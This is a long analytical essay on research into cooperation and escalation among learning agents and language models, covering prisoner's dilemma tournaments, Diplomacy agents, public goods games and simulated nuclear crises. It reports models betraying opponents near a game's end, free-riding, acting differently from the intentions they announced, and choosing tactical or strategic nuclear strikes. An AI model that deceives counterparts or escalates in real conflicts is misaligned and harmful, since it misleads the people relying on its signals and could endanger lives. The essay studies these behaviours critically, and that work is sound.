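| **Prisoner's dilemma, training partners only** | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 |
| **Six agents with two defectors** | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 |
| **One agent among seven retaliators** | 24.1–32.9 | 7.9–9.1 |
| **Chicken, training partners only** | 12.5–15.6 | 22.3–24.7 |
| **Five agents with three hawks** | 8.4–11.9 | 10.8–11.2 |
| **Two agents among six retaliators** | 24.6–30.1 | 15.6–17.7 |

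Agents trained on the group's reward did very well together, but in the prisoner's dilemma two defectors cut their scores by about two-thirds. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Training on a shared reward had taught them restraint without ever requiring them to defend it.

The agents trained on their own reward scored best among the retaliators, so the threat of retaliation seems to have done little to deter agents that could move on to another victim. The retaliators in the table cooperated until somebody defected against them, and then defected against everyone. A visitor could therefore defect once against each of the seven before that agent began to retaliate. At 4 points each, this would bring 28 points, close to what the self-interested agents scored. If the retaliators forgave one defection, the visitor could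 defect twice against each and earn 56 points. The self-interested agents scored between 33.3 and 52.3 in that case. The game also removed the lower scorer for 200 of its 1,000 steps after each round, so a victim usually couldn't retaliate immediately.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) changed several of these rules. Both players now leave the map briefly after each round, so a successful attacker no longer stays on while its victim is away. Agents trained on the group's reward now performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, although self-interested agents still did better across all the games combined. The payoffs, bots and game length also changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change affected the results.

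The new version also tests how agents respond to mistakes and provocation. Some bots play tit for tat but occasionally defect by accident, so an agent has to forgive them to do well. Others defect until the agent retaliates and then switch to tit for tat, so the agent has to punish them and then stop.

Neither version shows whether deterrence lasts among strangers. Testing that would require agents that had first learned restraint based on retaliation. The self-interested agents in the 2021 prisoner's dilemma had learned little restraint, since they scored only about 7 with their own training partners.

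### A known last round

Suppose two players know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 200 rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round 200, so both do better by defecting in it. Since they will defect in round 200 whatever happens before, a defection in round 199 has no consequences either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 198 and so on back to the first round. A player that starts defecting one round before its opponent gains 2 points, but if both players reason this way and defect from the first round, each scores 200 instead of the 600 they would get by always cooperating.

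The argument assumes that each player is certain the other will follow it. Suppose instead that the opponent plays tit for tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. With r rounds left, a player can defect throughout, or play tit for tat and defect only in the last round. The second plan earns 2(r − 1) more than the first against tit for tat and 1 less against a permanent defector, so it is better when p is above 1/(2r − 1). That threshold is about 0.5% with 100 rounds left, about 5% with 10 and a third with two, so a known end is most likely to undermine cooperation when it is near.

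Learning agents do not necessarily reason backward from the last round. Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation in games of exactly 100 rounds, which they consider long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable network might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end, and its opponents might then learn to defect earlier.

The language models that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96 points a round in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The average could not have been above 2.8 if both players had defected in every last round, so at least one player sometimes cooperated then. Deterrence can't explain that cooperation, because the opponent can no longer respond. The training method may explain it, because it gives an agent credit for helping an opponent that has treated it well, even in the last round.

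Agents that look for the best moment to attack may well find it near the end of a game, as the tuned deviators in Diplomacy did. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent facing retaliators in Melting Pot would probably do best to cooperate until shortly before step 1,000 and then defect. In the later version of Melting Pot, these games continue past step 1,000 and have a 10% chance of ending after every further 100 steps, so no agent can be sure which round is the last. An experimenter who tells a language model when a game ends gives it the same opportunity to attack late.

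### Attacks that disarm the victim

In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim can always defect in the next round, but a cyberattack or a military strike might leave the victim unable to respond. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can show how this affects deterrence.

Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another. As in the basic calculation of deterrence, cooperating throughout is then worth 30, and attacking a victim that retaliates for ever is worth 14. Now suppose that the victim keeps its ability to retaliate only with probability s. Otherwise the attacker disarms it and gets 5 in every round, or 50 in total. A strike is therefore worth

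14s + 50(1 − s) = 50 − 36s.

Restraint is worth more only if s, the victim's chance of being able to hit back, is above 20/36, or about 55.6%.

A longer future does little to help. If the chance of another round is w, then by the same calculation s must be above 1/(2w). This threshold is 5/9 at w = 0.9, and it never falls below a half, however long the players expect to interact. As in the basic calculation of deterrence, a longer future makes an attack less attractive because retaliation would last longer, but here it also gives a successful attacker more time to exploit its victim.

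Fear can cause an attack even when s is above the threshold. Suppose s is 0.8, so that a strike is worth 21.2. A player that is struck gets 0 in that round, then 1 a round if it can still retaliate and nothing if it can't, so its position is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If it believes there is a probability q that its opponent is about to strike, and that striking first would prevent this, restraint is worth 30(1 − q) + 7.2q. Striking first is then better if q is above about 39%, or above 6.5% when s is 0.6. Each player's readiness to strike first gives the other more reason to fear an attack.

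These numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest a problem for training. A learner that happens to disarm its opponent gets a large reward from then on, while the disarmed opponent gets no practice at retaliating. Agents trained through self-play could therefore learn to strike first before they learn to retaliate.

Melting Pot's Territory games have an attack of this kind. Nine players claim walls, and each claimed wall brings its owner occasional rewards. A player can also fire a beam that removes another player for the rest of the game and frees that player's walls for others to claim. In one version, each player starts in its own room, which makes a peaceful division easy.

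In that version, Leibo and colleagues used A3C, a standard algorithm, to train each agent on its own reward. These agents averaged 236 points with their training partners. When one aggressive bot replaced an agent, the others averaged 186. A single agent among eight aggressive bots scored only 27, and agents trained with the other two algorithms scored about 6. Doing well among these bots was possible, since an agent trained directly against them scored 273. Leibo and colleagues suggest that it is often best to wait until the bots have fought and then take over the territory of those that are gone.

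The agents' peaceful arrangement did not prepare them for attackers. But the games do not test the 5/9 threshold, because Leibo and colleagues did not vary the chance that a victim could fire back, and the scores don't measure how often agents attacked first. A direct test would train separate populations at different values of s and count the first strikes in each.

The bots received only the game's ordinary reward, but they had trained alongside agents that earned extra reward for firing at players. According to Leibo and colleagues, this made the bots fairly aggressive too, although they still mainly tried to claim territory. Adding attackers to a training pool can therefore teach agents to attack as well as to defend themselves.

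## What language models learn from people, and what further training does to it

Language models first learn from text written by people, who often cooperate, keep promises and forgive, so models already have habits when they start competing. Developers can train a model further, which changes its weights. They can also keep the models that do well and drop the others, which doesn't change any model's weights. When Piche and colleagues trained small language models to increase their own individual rewards, the models became greedy, but the experiment covered only three games.

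### Diplomacy without messages

Researchers met this problem in Diplomacy before language models could play it. The first player to hold 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. All units are equally strong, so a unit can take a defended province only with support from another unit, which may belong to a different player. In the version without messages, players cooperate mainly through such support.

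In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 games of Diplomacy between people. They then trained a copy further by self-play, with rewards for gaining supply centres and for the final result. They measured cooperation by counting how often players supported another power's unit, and how often that support was decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it.

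| | Share of support orders that helped another power | Share of those that were decisive |
|---|---|---|
| **People, with private messages** | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| **People, without messages** | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| **DipNet, imitation only** | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| **DipNet after self-play** | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, the agents supported other powers more often, but the support was half as likely to be decisive. Multiplying the two columns gives about 7.5 decisive acts of help per 1,000 support orders before self-play and 4.8 after. Paquette and colleagues link the decline to the way naive learners fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They may be right, but the figures would look the same if the agents had simply become worse at coordinating.

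Self-play had made DipNet little stronger overall. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes a more effective method that also starts from a network trained on human games. On each turn, the program draws some candidate moves for one player and some likely moves for the other six. It picks the candidate that leads to the best positions on average, as estimated by a network that predicts results. The playing network then learns to imitate these choices, and the cycle repeats. Seven equal agents would score 14.3% each. A single new agent scored between 19% and 26% against six copies of the original DipNet, while a single DipNet scored at most 2.3% against six new agents.

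Compared with the imitating network, the new agents supported other powers' defences much less and their moves much more. A supported move is often an attack on a third power, so cooperation had shifted from protecting other players towards attacking alongside them. Neighbouring powers were also at peace less often. But conflict between two powers on one turn still predicted conflict on the next about as well as before, so relations remained fairly stable. Because Diplomacy rewards conquest, the extra conflict may reflect better play rather than a greater readiness to fight for its own sake.

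Anthony and colleagues also examined an agent trained with the simpler algorithm Paquette and colleagues had used. It supported other powers less often than the imitating network but succeeded more often. This looks like the opposite of the 2019 result, but the two teams measured different things. Anthony and colleagues counted support as a share of all moves, and called it successful if the supported unit made the matching move, even if that unit didn't need the help.

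Moving away from human habits lowered the agent's score, but only in games with human-like players. In one version of the method, all the candidate moves came from the latest trained network, and the agent scored 14.3% against six copies of DipNet. It scored 20.7% when half the candidates came from the network that imitated people. Against a mixture of other trained agents, the change made almost no difference (16.0% and 16.4%).

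Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why self-play alone prepares agents poorly for playing with people. A game that involves cooperation may have a huge number of workable conventions. People use only a few of them, and nothing in self-play steers agents toward those few. An earlier agent called DORA, which learned without human data, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, it did well with copies of itself but poorly with human-like agents.

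Their remedy was to penalise an agent for departing from human play. The agent maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ),

where u(π) is the expected reward of its policy π, τ is a policy that imitates people, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each move a probability proportional to τ · exp(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected reward.

Suppose that people in some position keep an unspoken truce 90% of the time, and that breaking it is worth 0.1 more than keeping it. The agent breaks the truce 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. Restraint copied from people therefore survives this kind of training only if the penalty is large compared with the gain from abandoning it.

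Bakhtin and colleagues had their agent, Diplodocus, use a range of values for λ when predicting other players but a low value when choosing its own move. It could therefore anticipate human habits without following them closely. They tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew who was who. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. This shows that Diplodocus could play well with people, but predicting people accurately may also help a program choose when to betray them.

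### Tournaments between finished models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) subjected language models to selection without training them. They ran seven evolutionary tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and collected nearly 32,000 decisions from the models, each with a written reason.

Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies. The strategies included tit for tat, Pavlov and a "Bayesian" program that estimates which simple strategy its opponent is using and plays the best reply. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, with a limit of 30 rounds. The models were told this probability and instructed to maximise their total score.

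Each tournament had five phases. Between phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its average score relative to the mean, then rounded the results to keep the population constant. The basic models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the advanced models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and began with four copies each of the three models, the Bayesian program and a random player.

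| | Gemini copies at the end | OpenAI copies at the end | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic models, 10%** | 2 | 2 | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| **Basic models, 25%** | 2 | 2 | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| **Advanced models, 10%** | 2 | 3 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| **Advanced models, 25%** | 2 | 2 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| **Advanced models, 75%** | 16 | 0 | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| **Advanced models, 10%, random player always present** | 3 | 2 | 84.4% | 87.3% |
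| **Three companies' models, 10%** | 6 | 3 | 92.5% | 95.7% |

When each round had a 10% or 25% chance of being the last, the models mostly maintained their numbers. At 75%, the only survivors were Gemini and a variant of tit for tat that defects in the first round. GPT-4o mini died out, as did tit for tat and every other strategy that opened by cooperating.

Gemini's behaviour fits the basic calculation of deterrence, in which permanent retaliation deters defection only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when that chance was 90%, 77% when it was 75%, and 2% when it was 25%. It may have worked this out or recalled standard advice about short games. In a sample of its written reasons from the 25% tournament, it cooperated 63% of the time when it mentioned how long the match might last, and 82% when it did not.

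GPT-4o mini never defected first in the 75% tournament, so its cooperation seems not to have depended on the threat of retaliation. Its higher cooperation rate there, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as the model becoming even more cooperative, may be misleading because matches lasted only about 1.3 rounds on average. Roughly three-quarters of its moves were therefore opening moves, and it had few chances to retaliate.

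In the last tournament, Claude returned to cooperation 62.6% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 47.3% for the OpenAI model and 9.1% for Gemini. When a match has a 90% chance of another round, an opponent gains by exploiting a player that forgives more than about 26% of defections. Claude and the OpenAI model were therefore open to exploitation if they always forgave at these rates. Few opponents tried, since all three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Claude finished with five copies, behind Gemini and the Bayesian program with six each. The OpenAI model was less forgiving than Claude but fell to three, so forgiveness alone didn't determine which models survived.

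These results are weak evidence about the companies' current models, which are several generations newer. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with 20 or 24 agents, so a small difference in scores could determine whether a strategy gained a copy.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) matched language models against 240 classic strategies. The models tended to cooperate first, retaliate when provoked and forgive, and they did about as well as the best classic strategies. The comparison with people is much weaker, because it involved only ten participants and the paper contradicts itself on whether the people or the models adapted faster.

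### Strategies that models write on request

A model's usual behaviour doesn't show how well it could attack if a user wanted it to. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 strategies of each kind for each style of prompt. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

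Claude's programs often compared their running score with the opponent's, but GPT-4o's did not. Claude frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy when the prompt described academic researchers deciding whether to share their findings. It stopped refusing when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's strategies earned these average payoffs per round. The table shows the row player's payoff.

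| | Other is aggressive | Other is cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Aggression does better than cooperation against aggressive agents, so a few cooperators can't gain ground in a population of them. In a large population with only these two types, cooperators need a share of about 22% to gain ground. Tit for tat needs only 0.25% among permanent defectors in a 200-round match. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned only 1.55 against aggressive ones, which did better against cooperators than against each other.

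After Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to criticise and revise its strategies, the aggressive ones scored 2.20 against each other and 2.57 against cooperative ones. The aggressive strategies had improved largely by cooperating more. Cooperative strategies now scored higher than aggressive ones against every type of opponent.

Willis and colleagues simulated selection among 12 agents. At each step, all the agents played each other, and a copy of one agent replaced another chosen at random. Higher-scoring agents were more likely to be copied. Each agent kept its attitude but drew a new strategy with that attitude for every match. Each run ended when only one attitude remained. If attitude made no difference to the score, aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs that began with four agents of each attitude, and in 67% of runs that began with eight aggressive agents. The table shows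 how often they took over in 100 runs per setting. In the settings with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, basic prompt** | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| **GPT-4o, after self-criticism** | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| **GPT-4o, real-world scenario** | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
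| **Claude, basic prompt** | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| **Claude, after self-criticism** | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

Without noise, aggressive strategies did worse than the chance level in every case but one, where they about matched it. Selection therefore mostly favoured the cooperative and neutral strategies, which played much like tit for tat.

Noise usually helped aggression. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides attacks, because a victim can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. But noise also narrowed the differences between payoffs, so chance had more influence on the outcome. Against cooperative opponents, GPT-4o's revised cooperative strategies led the aggressive ones by 0.42 points a round without noise and by only 0.14 with it. With noise, aggressive strategies took over in 28% and 63% of those runs, close to the 33% and 67% expected if attitude didn't matter.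 The one result above the chance level, Claude's 37%, could be due to luck in 100 runs. Noise therefore seems to have weakened selection against aggression without giving aggression an advantage.

### Reasoning models in public goods games

Selection can change which models people use, but it can't make any one model greedier. Evidence about training has to come from comparing models trained differently, or the same model before and after training.

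*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and its members shared it equally. If all seven belonged to the same pool, a contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the contributor, so an agent always earned more that round by keeping the token.

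Agents could also choose between two groups. In one, members could spend a token to take 3 tokens from another member or give that member 1. The table shows average contributions and the share of free riders, defined as agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% |
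| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 30% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, all of which contributed less than the four ordinary models. The written reasons differed too. One o1-mini agent wrote that it should contribute nothing because its group had no way to enforce cooperation.

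This doesn't establish that training in reasoning caused the free-riding, because the models also differ in size, data and other training. More reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation, since o3-mini's average contributions rose as it reasoned more, although free-riding fell and then rose. The high-effort setting and o1-preview also had only one run each, compared with five for the others.

Language models also enforced cooperation differently from people. In the human experiment on which the game was based, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. All the language models rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Its agents contributed steadily but would rarely have punished a free rider, so their restraint resembles that of doves more than that of retaliators.

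### One model before and after post-training

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared models more closely by following seven families of small open models through their training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Developers then train it on human preferences or other rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds in seven games and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

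Two of the games were a public goods game and a donation game, a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can accept a loss to benefit the other two. The first two columns average the cooperation rates in these two games when the models saw 40 rounds. The last column shows how much cooperation changed, across six games, when the models saw 40 rounds instead of two.

| | Donation game | Public goods game | Change with longer history |
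|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 54% | 58% | −1.2 points |
| **After fine-tuning on examples** | 14% | 38% | −8.1 points |
| **After training on preferences or rewards** | 10% | 37% | −10.9 points |

Base models may not have learned much of a habit of cooperation from people, so the fall from 54% to 10% may not reflect the loss of one. In the donation game, their cooperation rate stayed between 53% and 54% whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 times the donor's cost or 1.1 times. A model choosing at random would behave in much the same way. In some other games, however, base models cooperated well over half the time, so random choice can't explain all their cooperation.

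The effect of a longer history is harder to attribute to confusion in the base models, because it is measured by comparing each version with itself. Both post-trained versions cooperated less with the longer history in all seven families. Retaliation needs some memory, but two rounds are enough for tit for tat. A 40-round record also shows the model older defections. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model stops cooperating after a defection, its partner has a reason to stop too, and cooperation fails if neither readily resumes it.

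Some of the models' reactions to past play can't have been strategic. In another test, Liu and colleagues told models that they were playing the final round of a public goods game. A player then earns more by not contributing, whatever happened earlier, so one that cared only about its own score would ignore the record of earlier play. Showing the models that record lowered contributions by an average of 16 points in the fine-tuned models and 12 in those trained further. The effect varied greatly between model families.

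Most of the extra sensitivity to history appeared when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. That later training added only 2.8 points on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Cooperation fell even though none of this post-training consisted of matches against other agents, so the drop isn't evidence that competition makes models less cooperative.

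Testing a model with a single question can also give the wrong impression of its restraint. In a public goods game played once, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than models that had only imitated examples, but over 200 rounds they contributed 0.8 percentage points less often. Further training can partly reverse the decline. In one model family, a later stage of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation in both single and repeated games, though the model remained more sensitive to a long history than its base version.

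### Lessons from one game applied to another

Competitive training would matter more if it changed how a model behaves outside the games it trained on. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) studied a related effect without changing any weights. Four language models played a series of games. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson that the researchers added to later prompts. The series began with prisoner's dilemmas of only three rounds and ended with a ten-round public goods game in which agents could punish each other.

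Agents that had played the whole series earned 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by agents that played only that game. One agent cited lessons from the prisoner's dilemma as a reason to defect from the first round, before anyone had defected against it.

The agents earned less because of the lessons, not because they had played the earlier games. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the same series of games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents earned 251.1 tokens, more than those that had skipped the earlier games. The lessons were still sound in theory, because backward induction leads to defection in a game of known length, whether it has three rounds or ten.

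Earnings can fall without a drop in cooperation, though, because punishment also uses up tokens. In a separate test of the same game, letting agents send one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut earnings from 184.4 to 127.5. Other agents exploited and punished those that announced their cooperation. In the main experiment, however, contributions also fell faster among agents that had received the strategic lessons.

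A lesson in a prompt lasts only until a developer deletes the text, whereas a change to the model's weights remains. Zero-sum self-play, as in SPIRAL, changes a model's weights, and its best-known result is better reasoning. Because o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned longer, the free-riding of o1-mini doesn't show that such training makes a model greedy in other games.

A direct test would train one copy of a model against itself on zero-sum games and another copy, for just as long, on puzzles with no opponent. Both would then play unfamiliar mixed-motive games, some against opponents that retaliate and some against opponents that never do. The copy trained on puzzles is essential because Liu and colleagues found that a model can become less cooperative even after training that involves no opponents. If the copy trained on zero-sum games exploited only the opponents that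 never retaliate, it would have learned to hold back only when it faces retaliation.

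## Why language models escalate in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of rival states in simulated crises, and the models have often escalated, sometimes to nuclear strikes. The researchers used already trained models and did not update their weights during the experiments, even when a model played a copy of itself. The results therefore show how existing models behave in simulated conflicts, but not whether training them against each other would make them more or less likely to escalate.

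In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment in which five language models ran invented nations, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers' summary, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Stanford HAI, 2024), reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that in some cases they used nuclear weapons. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare.

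### Nuclear crises between finished models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with better nuclear forces and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

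On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it would do (its signal) and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. The 30 possible actions formed an escalation ladder. Payne numbered them but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The table gives some of the steps.

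| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| **Complete surrender** | −95 |
| **Return to pre-crisis positions** | 0 |
| **All-out conventional war** | 100 |
| **Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration** | 125 |
| **Nuclear threat against the opponent's forces** | 350 |
| **Tactical nuclear strike on a military target** | 450 |
| **Nuclear threat against major cities** | 850 |
| **Strategic nuclear war** | 1,000 |

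After each turn, territory shifted towards the side with the higher-numbered action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that got far enough ahead won immediately. Actions numbered 125 or above had a 5–15% chance of an accident, which moved them one to three steps up the ladder. The opponent did not learn that the escalation was unintended.

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. GPT-5.2 was the most reliable. Its actions matched its signals 75% of the time, and when they didn't, it usually did less than it had announced.

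No model chose any of the eight options that gave ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence instead. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

### What the 95% figure counts

Accounts of the experiment differ on what happened in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling in its headline but quotes Payne as saying there was tactical nuclear use in 95% of games.

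In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's paper, both sides went at least as far as nuclear signaling, and at least one side took an action numbered 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond 125 in 40 turns.

The second figure slightly overstates what the models did, because actions above 450 include threats against cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat without anyone having used a nuclear weapon, so nuclear strikes may have occurred in fewer than 20 games.

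The totals also include accidents. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action it had chosen. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately, and only once. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make an action more extreme. It also points out that even the most aggressive model took actions at 450 or above in at most 11% of its choices.

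Counting by game can make a rare choice look common, because a game counts as nuclear if either side strikes once. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, single questions about how a state should respond to a crisis. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8–22%. If two players each had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at every choice, regardless of what had happened before, about 47% of games of average length in Payne's simulation would include at least one strike. Counting by game therefore explains some, but far from all, of the difference between 2% and 95%.

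Nuclear escalation seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions of any kind, including threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Payne's summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), both give this figure for the use of nuclear weapons. For actions at 450 or above, however, the paper itself gives 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix.

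### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. The table shows each model's average action on the numbered ladder.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 187 | 198 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 183 | 180 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 78 | 200 |

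Only GPT-5.2 changed much when games had a deadline. It reached 450 or above in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of the eight with one.

In one game, the side that held more territory after turn 15 would win a whole mineral concession. GPT-5.2, which was behind on the last turn, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Like the agents in Diplomacy that broke their contracts late, it attacked when its opponent had no time left to respond.

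But the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. In one deadline scenario, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, defeat meant the end of the government and the nation's independence. The scenarios without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power, with less at stake. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no deadline applied, which would be good evidence that the deadline mattered, but his list of games without deadlines doesn't include that scenario.

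### A game that ends with the first attack

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, copies of the same model chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection. A game without an attack stopped after ten periods, but in the basic version the models knew only that the number of periods was unknown.

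Other versions added a third player, told the models there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send public messages. Four models each played every version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows how many ended in war. The figures for individual models follow from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

| | Basic version | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
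| **GPT-5** | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| **Gemini** | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| **All four** | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. Deterrence could not develop because an attack ended the game, which made retaliation impossible. An attacker gave up only the peace that might have followed.

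The value of that peace is unclear because the prompt gave no numbers and didn't specify whether payoffs from successive periods were added together. If they were, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 90% chance of another period, lasting peace would be worth 30 and an attack on a peaceful opponent only 5. Doing nothing would then be better unless the opponent was more than 96% likely to attack immediately. If only the current period counted, attacking would always be better.

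GPT-5 wrote that attacking would avoid the worst outcome, while Sonnet compared a single gain with a continuing series of peaceful periods. These reasons suggest that the models interpreted the game's rules differently, which may explain part of the difference in their aggression.

A third player adds another way for war to start, but individual players were also more likely to attack. About 62% did so in the three-player games, compared with 49% in the basic version. When the models knew the game's length, some reasoned backward from the last period, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period.

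Allowing messages lowered the war rate, but probably not because of their content. Models could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first period, before any model had read one. The share of games with a first-period war still fell from 64% to 41%. The models must have become more peaceful because they knew they could communicate, or because the prompt mentioned communication.

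### Do some models have a disposition to escalate?

Researchers offer three competing explanations for why models escalate. Payne attributes much of their behaviour to the models' own dispositions. Panda and Reddie (*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, 2026) blame the models' training text. League and Dawson (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026) suspect the games' objectives.

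The best evidence that escalation depends on a model's disposition is that different models behave differently in the same game. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at the bottom of the nuclear part of the escalation ladder, while Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16 turns. Payne sees similar personalities in his earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments with Alloui-Cros. Affonso tested 25 models in 38 games for *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Google models cooperated until punishment became impossible and then always defected, as agents restrained only by the threat of punishment would.

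Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, because people reward harmless answers, and that a deadline can overcome this reluctance. Panda and Reddie reverse his hypothesis, describing such training as the cause of the escalation. Rivera's results fit Payne's version because, according to Stanford HAI, the most escalatory of the five models was the only one not trained on human feedback.

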